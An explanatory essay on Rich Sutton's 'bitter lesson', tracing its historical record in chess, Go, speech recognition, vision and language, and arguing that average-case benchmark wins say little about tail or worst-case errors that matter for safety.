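# The Bitter Lesson as an Argument Against Hand-Specified World Knowledge

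## The bitter lesson and the argument built on it

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain in the long run. Rich Sutton (2019) named the claim in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. He won the 2024 Turing Award.

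Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" as advice to researchers on where to put their effort. Others have since turned it into advice on building products, and the same reasoning counts against writing explicit world knowledge into a system, even when that knowledge is meant to make the system safe. But the essay contains no claim about safety or reliability, so extending the argument to safety requires at least one premise that Sutton didn't supply. Whether that premise holds is mostly an empirical question.

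### What Sutton argued

Sutton bases the lesson on four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

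Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, a generalisation of Moore's law. Most researchers work as though their computing budget were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, the available computation grows enormously. If the cost halves every two years, for example, the same money buys about 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A method that can turn extra computation into better results improves without anyone changing it, whereas a list of rules improves only when somebody writes more rules.

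Sutton favours search and learning because they are the two methods that seem to him to scale without limit as computation grows. Search means working through many possible courses of action and their consequences before choosing one. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers to fit data or experience. With more computation, a search can go deeper and a learning system can be larger and take in more examples, without needing a new idea about the domain.

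Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it worse at using computation. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that starting from human knowledge never has to be bad but "has always turned out to be bad", and added that he was speculating about why. The third observation, that built-in knowledge holds back progress, is therefore a pattern he sees in the record, not something he has proved, and his psychological explanation for it is tentative.

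The essay's other general point is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. Sutton argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He considers these part of the outside world, and he wants researchers to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture its complexity. These methods must be able to search for good approximations themselves, rather than rely on researchers to find them.

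Sutton objects to specifying knowledge by hand, not to world models, the internal models a system uses to predict what will happen. In the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, he calls for world models and planning, provided the knowledge in them can be learned. In 2026 he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis. As summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it runs.

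### How much "built-in knowledge" covers

Hand-specified world knowledge means facts, rules, equations, features or constraints about a domain that people write into a system instead of having the system learn them. Sutton does not treat all of these alike.

| Grade of knowledge | Example | Sutton's position in the 2019 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | "A traffic cone marks a closed lane" | Against |
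| Features (quantities for the system to look for in its input) | Edges in an image, phonemes in speech | Against, with these examples |
| Equations of motion | Newton's laws inside a simulator | No mention; his reasoning counts against them |
| Symmetries and conservation laws | "Turning the whole scene leaves the physics unchanged" | Against symmetries by name; no mention of conservation laws |
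| Network architecture | Convolution in image recognition | Accepts convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" |
| Rules of a game | The legal moves in chess | No objection; the game programs he praises relied on them |

Two of these rows are in tension. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so when an object moves left, the network's response to it moves left too. People built in that symmetry. Yet Sutton mentions convolution as part of the success of modern vision systems, a few paragraphs before he lists symmetries among the things to leave out. The most natural reading is that he is talking about degree, and that vision systems did well because their designers had reduced the built-in part to very little.

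Sutton's later remarks fit that reading. In a lecture at MIT, he said he wanted to design an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). But he also predicted in that lecture that future textbooks would advise building in some good domain knowledge, with the emphasis on knowledge that the agent grows for itself, so he is not now asking for a strict ban on hand-specified knowledge.

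Equations and symmetries are the hardest kinds of built-in knowledge to judge by Sutton's essay. He argues that building in "how we think we think" does not work. This fits edge detectors and chess maxims, which came from people's ideas about how they see and play, but not Newton's laws, which did not come from introspection. However, he also says that AI agents should not contain "what we have discovered", which does cover Newton's laws. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, quotes two researchers who would treat equations and symmetries differently from other built-in knowledge. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, reported that some problems in lattice field theory are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once people enforce the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more to domains where knowledge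 is weak or hard to express mathematically. If Rezende is right, the essay's examples, which come from games and perception, provide little evidence about domains with well-tested equations.

The rules of a game are a special case because they define the domain, so they are exact and complete. Nobody has rules like that for a road or a hospital ward.

Training data falls outside the definition because the system learns from it, yet data can carry a great deal of human knowledge. Anna Rogers emphasizes this in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. She separates a "soft" reading of the lesson, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote, so she doubts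 that they support even the soft reading. Sutton himself is undecided. He told Patel that LLMs clearly use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rodney Brooks had earlier complained in *A Better Lesson* that a method that reduces the need for one sort of human ingenuity may require ingenuity somewhere else.

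Designing a system for one job is also different from building knowledge of that job into it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson and argues that, as scale grows, engineers need to know less about proteins, but a protein-folding system still benefits from concentrating on them. So the lesson is no reason to prefer one model for everything over a narrow system for a narrow and dangerous job.

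### From research advice to safety advice

The plainest examples of people applying the lesson where errors can kill come from self-driving cars. George Hotz, who started the driver-assistance company comma and blogs as geohot, observed in *where the bitter lesson ends* (2024) that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones. He argued that people learn about cones from data, so a self-driving codebase should not mention them either, and he quoted Sutton in support.

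Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI software, made a longer case in a post on X after a talk at a computer vision conference, as Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported. He defended "end-to-end" driving, in which one neural network goes from camera images to steering and acceleration, against designs that separate perception, prediction and planning. In his list of advantages, which the blogger qwagrox reproduces, he argues that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data, that the interfaces between the three separate stages are ill-defined, that the end-to-end approach scales easily to the "fat and long tail" of real-world robotics, and that overall it is "on the correct side of scaling w.r.t. the bitter lesson".

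In the version that Futu News carried, his first example is a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and crossing into the oncoming lane. The example supports his side well because a rule such as "never cross the centre line" is easy to write but gives the wrong answer when the road is empty and the puddle is deep, and each patch to the rule leads to another exception. Neither man claims that the bitter lesson proves a system safe. A viewer's notes on Elluswamy's talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, even list "interpretability and safety guarantees" among the main challenges of the end-to-end approach.

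Pressure also comes from the other direction. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy institute, urged the US National Science Foundation to put $80 million to $100 million over five years into an institute for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and its report devotes a section to a "safety-critical standard". Somebody who wanted to use the bitter lesson to refuse all such proposals would need an argument like this one:

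1. Systems with built-in knowledge of their domain have repeatedly lost to general methods that used more computation.
2. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so the same thing will happen in domains where hand-specified knowledge still holds its place.
3. Knowledge that people build in today holds back the general method that would otherwise overtake it.
4. The measure on which general methods won is the measure that safety needs.
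5. So people should not build world knowledge into AI systems, even for safety.

Sutton argues for something close to the first three premises. The fourth is unstated, but the conclusion about safety does not follow without it, because the history shows only that general methods end up better at winning games, transcribing speech and labelling images.

The three stated premises also carry less weight in a safety argument than in a debate about research strategy. Sutton predicts that general methods will win but does not say when. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means 5, 20 or 100 years, and adds that until then a hybrid of knowledge and computation may be the best choice. A safety decision concerns a particular system put into use at a particular time. Sutton's second observation is that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so an engineer could agree with the whole essay and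 still write a braking rule into next year's car.

The claim that built-in knowledge holds back progress is about the learning method. It is strongest when the knowledge is part of the learner and limits what the learner can represent. A separate check on the learner's output, such as a speed limiter, makes the system somewhat less flexible in use, but it is hard to see how it would stop anyone from training a better network behind it.

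The remaining premise is about measures. One could defend it by arguing that a system that improves in general improves everywhere, including in rare and dangerous cases. Elluswamy's line about the fat and long tail asserts this. He lists it as a separate advantage from the bitter lesson, which is right because it needs its own evidence. Critics have made the opposite mistake. A commentary in TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) claims that Sutton's essay advocates giving less consideration, or perhaps none, to safety, security and transparency, because it has a single goal. That is an overstatement, since Sutton does not mention these subjects and so does not advise neglecting them.

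### Average, tail and worst case

Testing the premise requires defining the different measures. Let L(f, x) be the loss of system f on case x, for instance 1 if f gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Let D be the distribution of cases, H a set of rare, high-stakes cases, and S a stated set of cases the system must handle.

- Average-case performance: Average(f) = the mean of L(f, x) when x comes from D.
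- Tail performance: Tail(f) = the same mean, taken only over cases x that lie in H.
- Worst-case performance: Worst(f) = the maximum of L(f, x) over every x in S, however rare.

Most machine learning minimises average error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes how training for the average gives accurate but brittle systems, while training for the worst case gives robust but overly conservative ones. It proposes a target in between, in which a system has to withstand most small changes to its input but not all of them. The worst case is also hard to measure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that finding the most damaging change to an input is a nonconvex problem for most modern models, so a search can stop at a bad case without finding the worst one, and a failed search for errors is weak evidence that there are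 none.

A good average says surprisingly little about the tail. If hazardous cases make up a fraction p of all cases, then

Average(f) = (1 − p) × Ordinary(f) + p × Tail(f),

where Ordinary(f) is the mean loss on everything outside H. Since no term can be negative, Tail(f) can be at most Average(f) / p. Suppose one case in a thousand is hazardous and the average error is 1%. The formula then caps the error rate on hazardous cases at 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, or 1,000%, which is no cap at all. To guarantee from the average alone that the system fails on no more than a tenth of the hazards, the average error would have to fall to 0.01%.

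Sutton's phrase "good approximations" needs careful reading, because an approximation can be good on one measure and bad on another. For example, for x between 0 and 1, the mean of the function xⁿ is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows, but its value at x = 1 is always 1.

Three further terms describe what people know about a system's errors. Predictability is how well they can tell in advance where and how often the system will fail. Calibration is how closely the system's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 90% of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 90% confidence are right. A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that the risk of a system in a stated use is acceptably low. Anyone presenting one may draw on any of the measures above, but must always state which cases the argument covers and the consequences of an error in them.

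The agents that Sutton wants are especially hard to predict. If an agent keeps learning in use, as the big world hypothesis requires, it will soon differ from the version tested before release.

### Ten thousand cases

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 cases, 10 are hazardous. System A is a general method that learned its task. Two separate teams built systems B and C by hand. B's team thought of the hazards and wrote cautious rules for them, while C's team did not foresee them.

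| System | Errors in all 10,000 cases | Average error | Errors in the 10 hazardous cases | Tail error | Worst case among the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (learned) | 100 | 1% | 5 | 50% | Failure |
| B (hand-built) | 800 | 8% | 0 | 0% | No failure |
| C (hand-built) | 800 | 8% | 10 | 100% | Failure |

On average A is eight times as good as B or C, so a contest scored in the usual way would count as another instance of the bitter lesson. But B is the best on the hazards. Hand specification has not helped C, which is as poor as B on average and worse than A on the hazards.

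One could fairly object that the average looks misleading only because it counts a hazardous error the same as a trivial one. If a hazardous error counts c times as much as an ordinary one, A's weighted total is 95 + 5c and B's is 800, so B is better when c exceeds 141. C's total is 790 + 10c, which is worse than A's at any value of c. If the ordinary error is an unnecessary stop and the hazardous one is a collision, c is probably far above 141. If both are typing mistakes, it is close to 1. A weighted average can therefore reflect what safety requires, provided somebody knows the weights and has enough hazardous cases to measure. The contests in Sutton's essay did not use such weights.

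A can be perfectly calibrated over the whole test and still be overconfident on the hazardous cases. Suppose it states 99% confidence in every answer and gets 9,900 of 10,000 right. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but it gets only five of the ten hazardous cases right.

B's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the ten hazards are a random sample of those B will meet, zero errors in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 hazardous cases without an error, and at one hazard per thousand cases, the testers would have to run about 300,000 cases to collect them. B may have the advantage that people can read its rules. If somebody can describe a hazard precisely, an engineer may be able to work out from the rules that B will handle it, without running 300 trials.

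The engineer can read C's rules just as easily and will find them in order. Nothing in them points to the ten hazards, because nobody on the team had thought of those. Learned systems have a similar problem. Rogers argues in the ICLR Blogposts essay that training text covers the common patterns of language almost automatically but misses a long tail of rare ones, and that nobody knows which patterns are missing. To tell B from C before an accident happens, the testers need hazardous cases from sources other than the team's own list, such as records of past accidents or an opponent who is trying to make the system fail.

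## The historical record: games, speech, vision and language

General methods eventually won in every field Sutton names. But the winning systems kept different amounts of hand-specified knowledge, and in chess and speech they kept more than he suggests.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It searched through sequences of legal moves, examining roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips, and used an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stopped. Nielsen, citing an overview by three of Deep Blue's builders, notes that this function used about 8,000 features of a position. Many of them came from experts who had analysed games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and the builders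 considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. The match counts against researchers who wanted programs to play the way people do, but Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as search.

AlphaZero is a much cleaner example. DeepMind's researchers gave it the rules of chess but no opening theory, human games or hand-made evaluation. The program played games against itself, and a neural network learned from them to score positions and suggest moves. In the 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, lost 6 and drew the rest. During play it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Its extra computation had gone into training, for which some 5,000 specialised chips generated the games.

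In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, and the new version won about ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. The first networks learned largely from scores produced by Stockfish's own hand-tuned evaluation, so the new system still drew on the old hand-coded knowledge through its training data. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. This fits Sutton's pattern well, including his claim that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. However, the search still contains many hand-designed rules about which moves to skip.

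Many chess programs can also consult endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Programmers compute the tables by using the rules to work backwards from final positions. The tables are guaranteed to be correct for those positions, unlike evaluations from Deep Blue's features or AlphaZero's network. This guarantee is possible only because the rules of chess are exact and complete.

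### Go

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it. Programmers in the 1980s and 1990s relied on libraries of patterns, standard openings and rules about when a group of stones is safe, and their programs played like weak amateurs. From 2006, programs improved quickly with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating many games that follow it.

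DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. The networks first learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and their input included hand-made quantities such as the number of free points next to a group. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, and its input was the position of the stones over the last few moves, without the hand-made quantities. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

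For comparison, DeepMind's researchers trained the same network architecture on human games. The resulting network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-play network did, but it played worse. Because the two networks differed mainly in the source of their training data, this is the best controlled evidence in the record that human knowledge can limit how well a system eventually performs. But the comparison tested the effect of human data, not of hand-written knowledge.

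AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of the Go board. Rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one, so the researchers could make eight training examples from each position. They left this out of AlphaZero because it also had to play chess, where the method doesn't work. AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. This supports Sutton's advice to leave out symmetries, in a domain where more practice requires only computation.

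### Speech recognition

Sutton's account of speech recognition is the least accurate of the four. He describes a 1970s competition, sponsored by the US defence research agency (ARPA, later DARPA), in which statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, such as parts of a phoneme, each of which produces different sounds with probabilities estimated from recordings.

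ARPA's programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and called for a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. One system, Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. Its builders wrote a grammar of permitted sentences, a dictionary of pronunciations and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program compiled these into one network of about 15,000 states, in which every complete path was a permitted sentence. To recognise an utterance, Harpy compared the sound with stored templates and followed only the most promising paths, a method now called beam search. It understood 95% of the test sentences.

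Harpy, the winner of the 1970s competition, relied on hand-written knowledge, which was part of the reason it won. According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme, Harpy's grammar limited it to about 33 possible next words at each point. BBN's system had to choose among about 196 and understood only 44% of its sentences. Harpy also needed less computation than its rivals. Sutton's version has some basis, since Harpy grew out of Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that used a Markov model, and a simple search through one network beat more elaborate designs.

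Statistical methods prevailed in speech recognition in the 1980s, through work at IBM and Carnegie Mellon. People still wrote the pronunciation dictionaries and often the grammars. Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system from the late 1980s, recognised 96% of words with its most restrictive grammar and 71% with none. Linguists nonetheless lost influence, and Rogers (2026), in her slides for the ICLR conference, repeats an old joke from the field that the recogniser gets better every time a linguist is fired.

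Deep learning took this much further. On Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, Microsoft researchers used a deep network in 2011 to cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016 another Microsoft team had reduced it to 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. More recent systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, have no pronunciation dictionary. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with transcripts. Sutton is right about the long-run direction, but statistics took about ten years longer than he implies to overtake hand-written knowledge.

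### Computer vision

David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, was among the most successful hand-designed features in computer vision. It finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each with 128 numbers that record the directions in which brightness changes. Lowe designed the numbers to stay nearly the same when an object moves, turns or changes size. A separate classifier then learned which combinations of these numbers indicate a cat or a car. Both sides of the later contest used learning but disagreed about whether people should design the features.

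In the 2012 ImageNet competition, systems labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. They were usually compared by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. The winner, a convolutional network named AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, more than 10 percentage points better than earlier models, according to *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024). AlexNet learned its own features, but its designers still supplied some knowledge about images. They kept convolution, and they added mirrored and shifted copies of the training images to train the network to ignore those changes.

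Google's vision transformer (2020) dropped convolution too. It cuts an image into square patches and uses attention, which lets the network learn how much each patch should draw on each of the others. Convolution relies on nearby pixels being related, which is usually true. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the QR code as an exception because its sharp transitions make neighbouring pixels useless for predicting each other. He notes that attention handles such images better.

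When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the vision transformer did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million labelled images, it did better. Counting only its top guess, it reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while a large convolutional network trained on the same larger dataset reached 87.5%. The best convolutional network in the paper's comparison, which its developers had trained differently, reached about 88.5%. The symmetry built into convolutional networks made up for a large shortage of data, but stopped helping once data were plentiful. It still helps with small datasets, and Walton's dissertation includes a compact transformer with a convolutional step restored at the input.

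Walton also observes that real data are often heavy-tailed, with few examples of many things a system must recognise. If built-in knowledge substitutes for data, it should stay useful longest for rare cases, which include many of the hazardous ones. The ImageNet scores can't confirm this because they combine common and rare difficulties.

### Language

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hand-written rules dominated machine translation for decades. From about 1990, researchers turned to statistical systems that learned from texts paired with their translations. Some researchers then tried to improve these systems by modelling syntax or meaning explicitly. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that neural translation made that work unnecessary, and attributes this to the bitter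 lesson.

The transformer began as a translation system. The abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced it, which Yousefi and Collins reprint, reports a BLEU score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Large language models came from training the same design on far more text with far more computation. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023.

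These models contain almost no hand-written grammar, but people wrote the text they learn from. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he called language models "in some ways" a classic case of the bitter lesson, because putting in more human knowledge makes them better, "so it feels good". He objects that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He argues that it has no goal, so it cannot find out during use whether what it said was right.

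Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training by reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, a reply to the interview, objects that if we threw away the knowledge acquired through evolution and culture, relearning it would take an enormous amount of computation.

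AlphaGo Zero's defeat of AlphaGo is the best precedent for Sutton's forecast, since AlphaGo was trained on human games and AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own. However, Rogers points out in the ICLR Blogposts essay that a game supplies free data of uniform quality, from whatever positions the researchers choose, and that text has none of these advantages. In her view, scale has made language models more dependent on human knowledge. She adds that developers now select training data to raise scores on chosen benchmarks, which she compares to the old practice of writing patterns by hand.

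*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) describes something closer to Sutton's pattern within language models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models to solve mathematics problems without worked examples from people. They found that the smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, needed a hand-designed reward to develop structured reasoning and self-checking. They report that the larger model, with one trillion parameters, developed both without that reward. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the larger model reached 89.1% after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one was at 71.7% after 5,200.

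The reward encouraged a way of setting out and checking an answer. It contained no facts about mathematics, so it was not world knowledge. The claim that it became redundant is also less certain than the scores, because Tang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run their ablations (comparisons with one component changed or removed) on anything but the smaller model. For both model sizes, they kept another hand-designed reward, which gave credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in marked sections and then stopping. When they tried a looser version of this reward on the smaller model, the model produced endless garbled text after its answers.

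The scores are averages over 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so an accuracy of 89.1% means about 210 failures in 1,920 attempts. These could be concentrated in three problems that the model almost never solves, or spread evenly at about seven per problem. Somebody relying on the model would want to know which, because concentrated failures are much easier to predict.

### What the contests measured

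| System | Result | Averaged over | Weight of one grave error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2018 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | Games against one opponent | Up to one game |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo, 2017 | 100 wins, 0 losses | Games against one opponent | Up to one game |
| Harpy, 1976 | 95% of sentences understood | Sentences from cooperative speakers | One sentence |
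| Microsoft on Switchboard, 2016 | 5.8% word error rate | Words in telephone conversations | One word, or a few |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% top-5 error | Photographs in 1,000 categories | One photograph |
| Transformer, 2017 | 28.4 BLEU | News sentences | A few missing word sequences |
| GPT-4 on MMLU, 2023 | 86.4% correct | Exam questions in 57 subjects | One question |

All seven results are averages, and the ones outside games cover ordinary cases. None includes a separate score for hazardous cases.

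Average scores can hide serious errors. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Hearing "fifteen" for "fifty" in a drug dose therefore counts the same as missing an "um", and an invented sentence adds only as many errors as it has words. BLEU has a similar weakness, because a translation that drops the word "not" can still share most of its word sequences with a correct one. Even a low average error can hide complete failure on rare cases. In 2015 the best ImageNet entry had a top-5 error of 3.57%. With that score, it could have got every photograph of a given kind wrong if that kind made up less than 1 in 28 of the test set.

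The two match results are a partial exception. Unlike a fixed set of photographs, a match tests for weaknesses, because one blunder can lose a game and the opponent is trying to cause one. But Kasparov had only six games to find Deep Blue's weaknesses, and Stockfish was not designed to look for AlphaZero's. Amateurs have since beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

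In chess, too, a program that averages has beaten one that calculates the worst case. Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply, so it computes the worst case as far ahead as it looks. AlphaZero instead averages the scores of the positions it has examined after a move. DeepMind's researchers suggested that averaging helps because a network's errors partly cancel out, whereas a worst-case search passes the largest error up to the final decision.

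*The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a reply to both Sutton and Brooks, argues that the dispute comes from confusing the metric with the goal. Researchers took up chess because they thought playing it well required human-like intelligence, but then a program won without it. The post argues that in speech and vision the metric matches the goal, since people want systems that recognise words and objects. For a safety engineer, the metric and the goal differ even in these fields, because some errors matter far more than others.

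The hand-built systems were not necessarily safer. BBN's recogniser failed on more than half of its ordinary sentences, and it was probably not dependable on rare ones. The contests provide no measurements of how either kind of system performed on rare inputs.

### Brooks's objections

Brooks, a roboticist, published his reply a week after Sutton's essay. He made six objections.

Brooks thought that making a network learn from data the symmetry that convolution builds in would be pedantic and would increase the resources needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. A year later, the vision transformer showed that he was wrong to think convolution had to be built in. But he was right that replacing it would take a lot of resources, since the transformer needed about 300 million images.

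Brooks's second objection is that human work moves into the training data. He cites a network that mistook a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign after researchers put pieces of tape on it to cause that error. A person would not make this mistake, he says, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He argues that collecting and labelling enough images to teach a network the same thing builds in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-correction stage would. The best answer is that a label gives the right output without specifying how to reach it, so people can label stop signs without knowing how they recognise them. That difference is real, but the human contribution remains large and can be hard to see. *Position* (2026), which examined the full text of 17,435 papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, found that a few families of pre-trained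 networks account for a large share of the pre-training behind supposedly "unsupervised" methods. Those methods' results may therefore reflect choices people made when assembling the original training data.

Brooks also argues that people still have to design the network and its training. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) goes further, suggesting that most advances came from inventing structures that can use more computation. At the time, no amount of computation would have let a plain 1990s network classify ImageNet. Better designs also reduce the computation needed. OpenAI researchers estimated that by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation than in 2012. This is a good argument against the slogan that scale is all anyone needs, but a weaker one against Sutton, who wants researchers to invent general methods. The transformer now works for text, images and speech, so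 its design relies little on knowledge specific to any of them.

The fourth objection is that people learn from a handful of examples while networks need millions, and that only very large companies can afford this training, which has a growing carbon footprint. One reply is that people also draw on evolution and years of seeing, and that a network already trained on a large dataset can often learn a new task from a few examples. The initial training is still just as expensive, but this objection is about who can afford the method rather than whether it performs better.

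Moore's law is also slowing, and Brooks estimates that a self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Nielsen expects advances such as specialised hardware and three-dimensional chips to keep the trend going, and guesses that computation per unit cost may grow by another factor of a million over the next few decades. If he is right, the lesson will hold for a long time. Power is still limited in a vehicle or a small robot, so a hand-written check that takes almost no computation is attractive there.

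Finally, engineers have responded to the shortage of power by building chips specialised for one network structure, which Brooks says will force them to design new hardware for each new problem. This prediction has held up less well than his other points because most modern networks mainly multiply large matrices, so a chip that does this quickly for one will usually do so for the next.

Brooks concludes that researchers should count everything a solution uses or emits, including human ingenuity and carbon. He doesn't list the consequences of errors, although the stop sign is an example of one. A commenter on his post thought that both men were right and that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out only incorrect solutions, but added that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

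### How the record was compiled

Sutton gives no method for choosing his cases. All four are fields in which general methods had already won by 2019. Nielsen lists some cases that Sutton left out, noting that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that progress in factorising large integers has come much more from human understanding than from faster computers. One could reply that these are not AI problems, but Nielsen thinks this defines AI as whatever is difficult to do with explicit methods, which would make the lesson true because of how its cases are selected.

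The record also omits general methods that failed. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver, a search program meant to solve any well-defined problem. It solved puzzles but not much else, and in the 1970s researchers turned to expert systems built from hand-written rules because those worked better. Someone compiling the record in 1975 might well have drawn the opposite lesson. Sutton could answer that computers were too slow then, which is probably true. But he could say the same whenever a general method loses, so his claim is hard to refute.

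Some displaced methods are still in use. Software that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs commonly uses SIFT to match points between images, although Sutton wrote that vision research had discarded it.

Yousefi and Collins drew 200 papers a year from CVPR for 2005 to 2024 (171 for the last year) and had three language models score each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five aspects of the bitter lesson. The scores for learning over engineering and for scalability rose over the period, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. The scores for search did not show a similar rise. No human expert checked the ratings. The models' ratings agreed fairly well on four aspects but poorly on the fifth, adherence to fundamental principles.

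Yousefi and Collins also compared the scores with citation counts. In most years the overall score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations, with a peak of 17% in 2015. From 2016 to 2021, papers with higher search scores received fewer citations when the other scores were equal. This result fits poorly with the lesson, since search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. But the five scores overlap so much that Yousefi and Collins advise caution about any single score.

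The count is good evidence that computer vision researchers came to adopt Sutton's approach, but weak evidence that they were right to, because an abstract describes what its authors set out to do and citations partly follow fashion. None of the five scores concerns the kinds of error a method makes.

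## What theory says about average and worst-case performance

The contests in the historical record measured average performance, and so do scaling laws, the formulas that researchers use to predict how much a model will improve with more computation. An average puts only a loose limit on rare errors. Mathematical results show what could tighten that limit, and some of them support the argument against hand-specified world knowledge while others weaken it.

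### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind researchers who in 2022 built a language model called Chinchilla. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the work, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted a formula to the results:

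Loss(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a large body of text. The terms with N and D shrink as the model and its training data grow, but E, the irreducible loss, stays the same. It is the uncertainty about the next token that even a perfect model would have.

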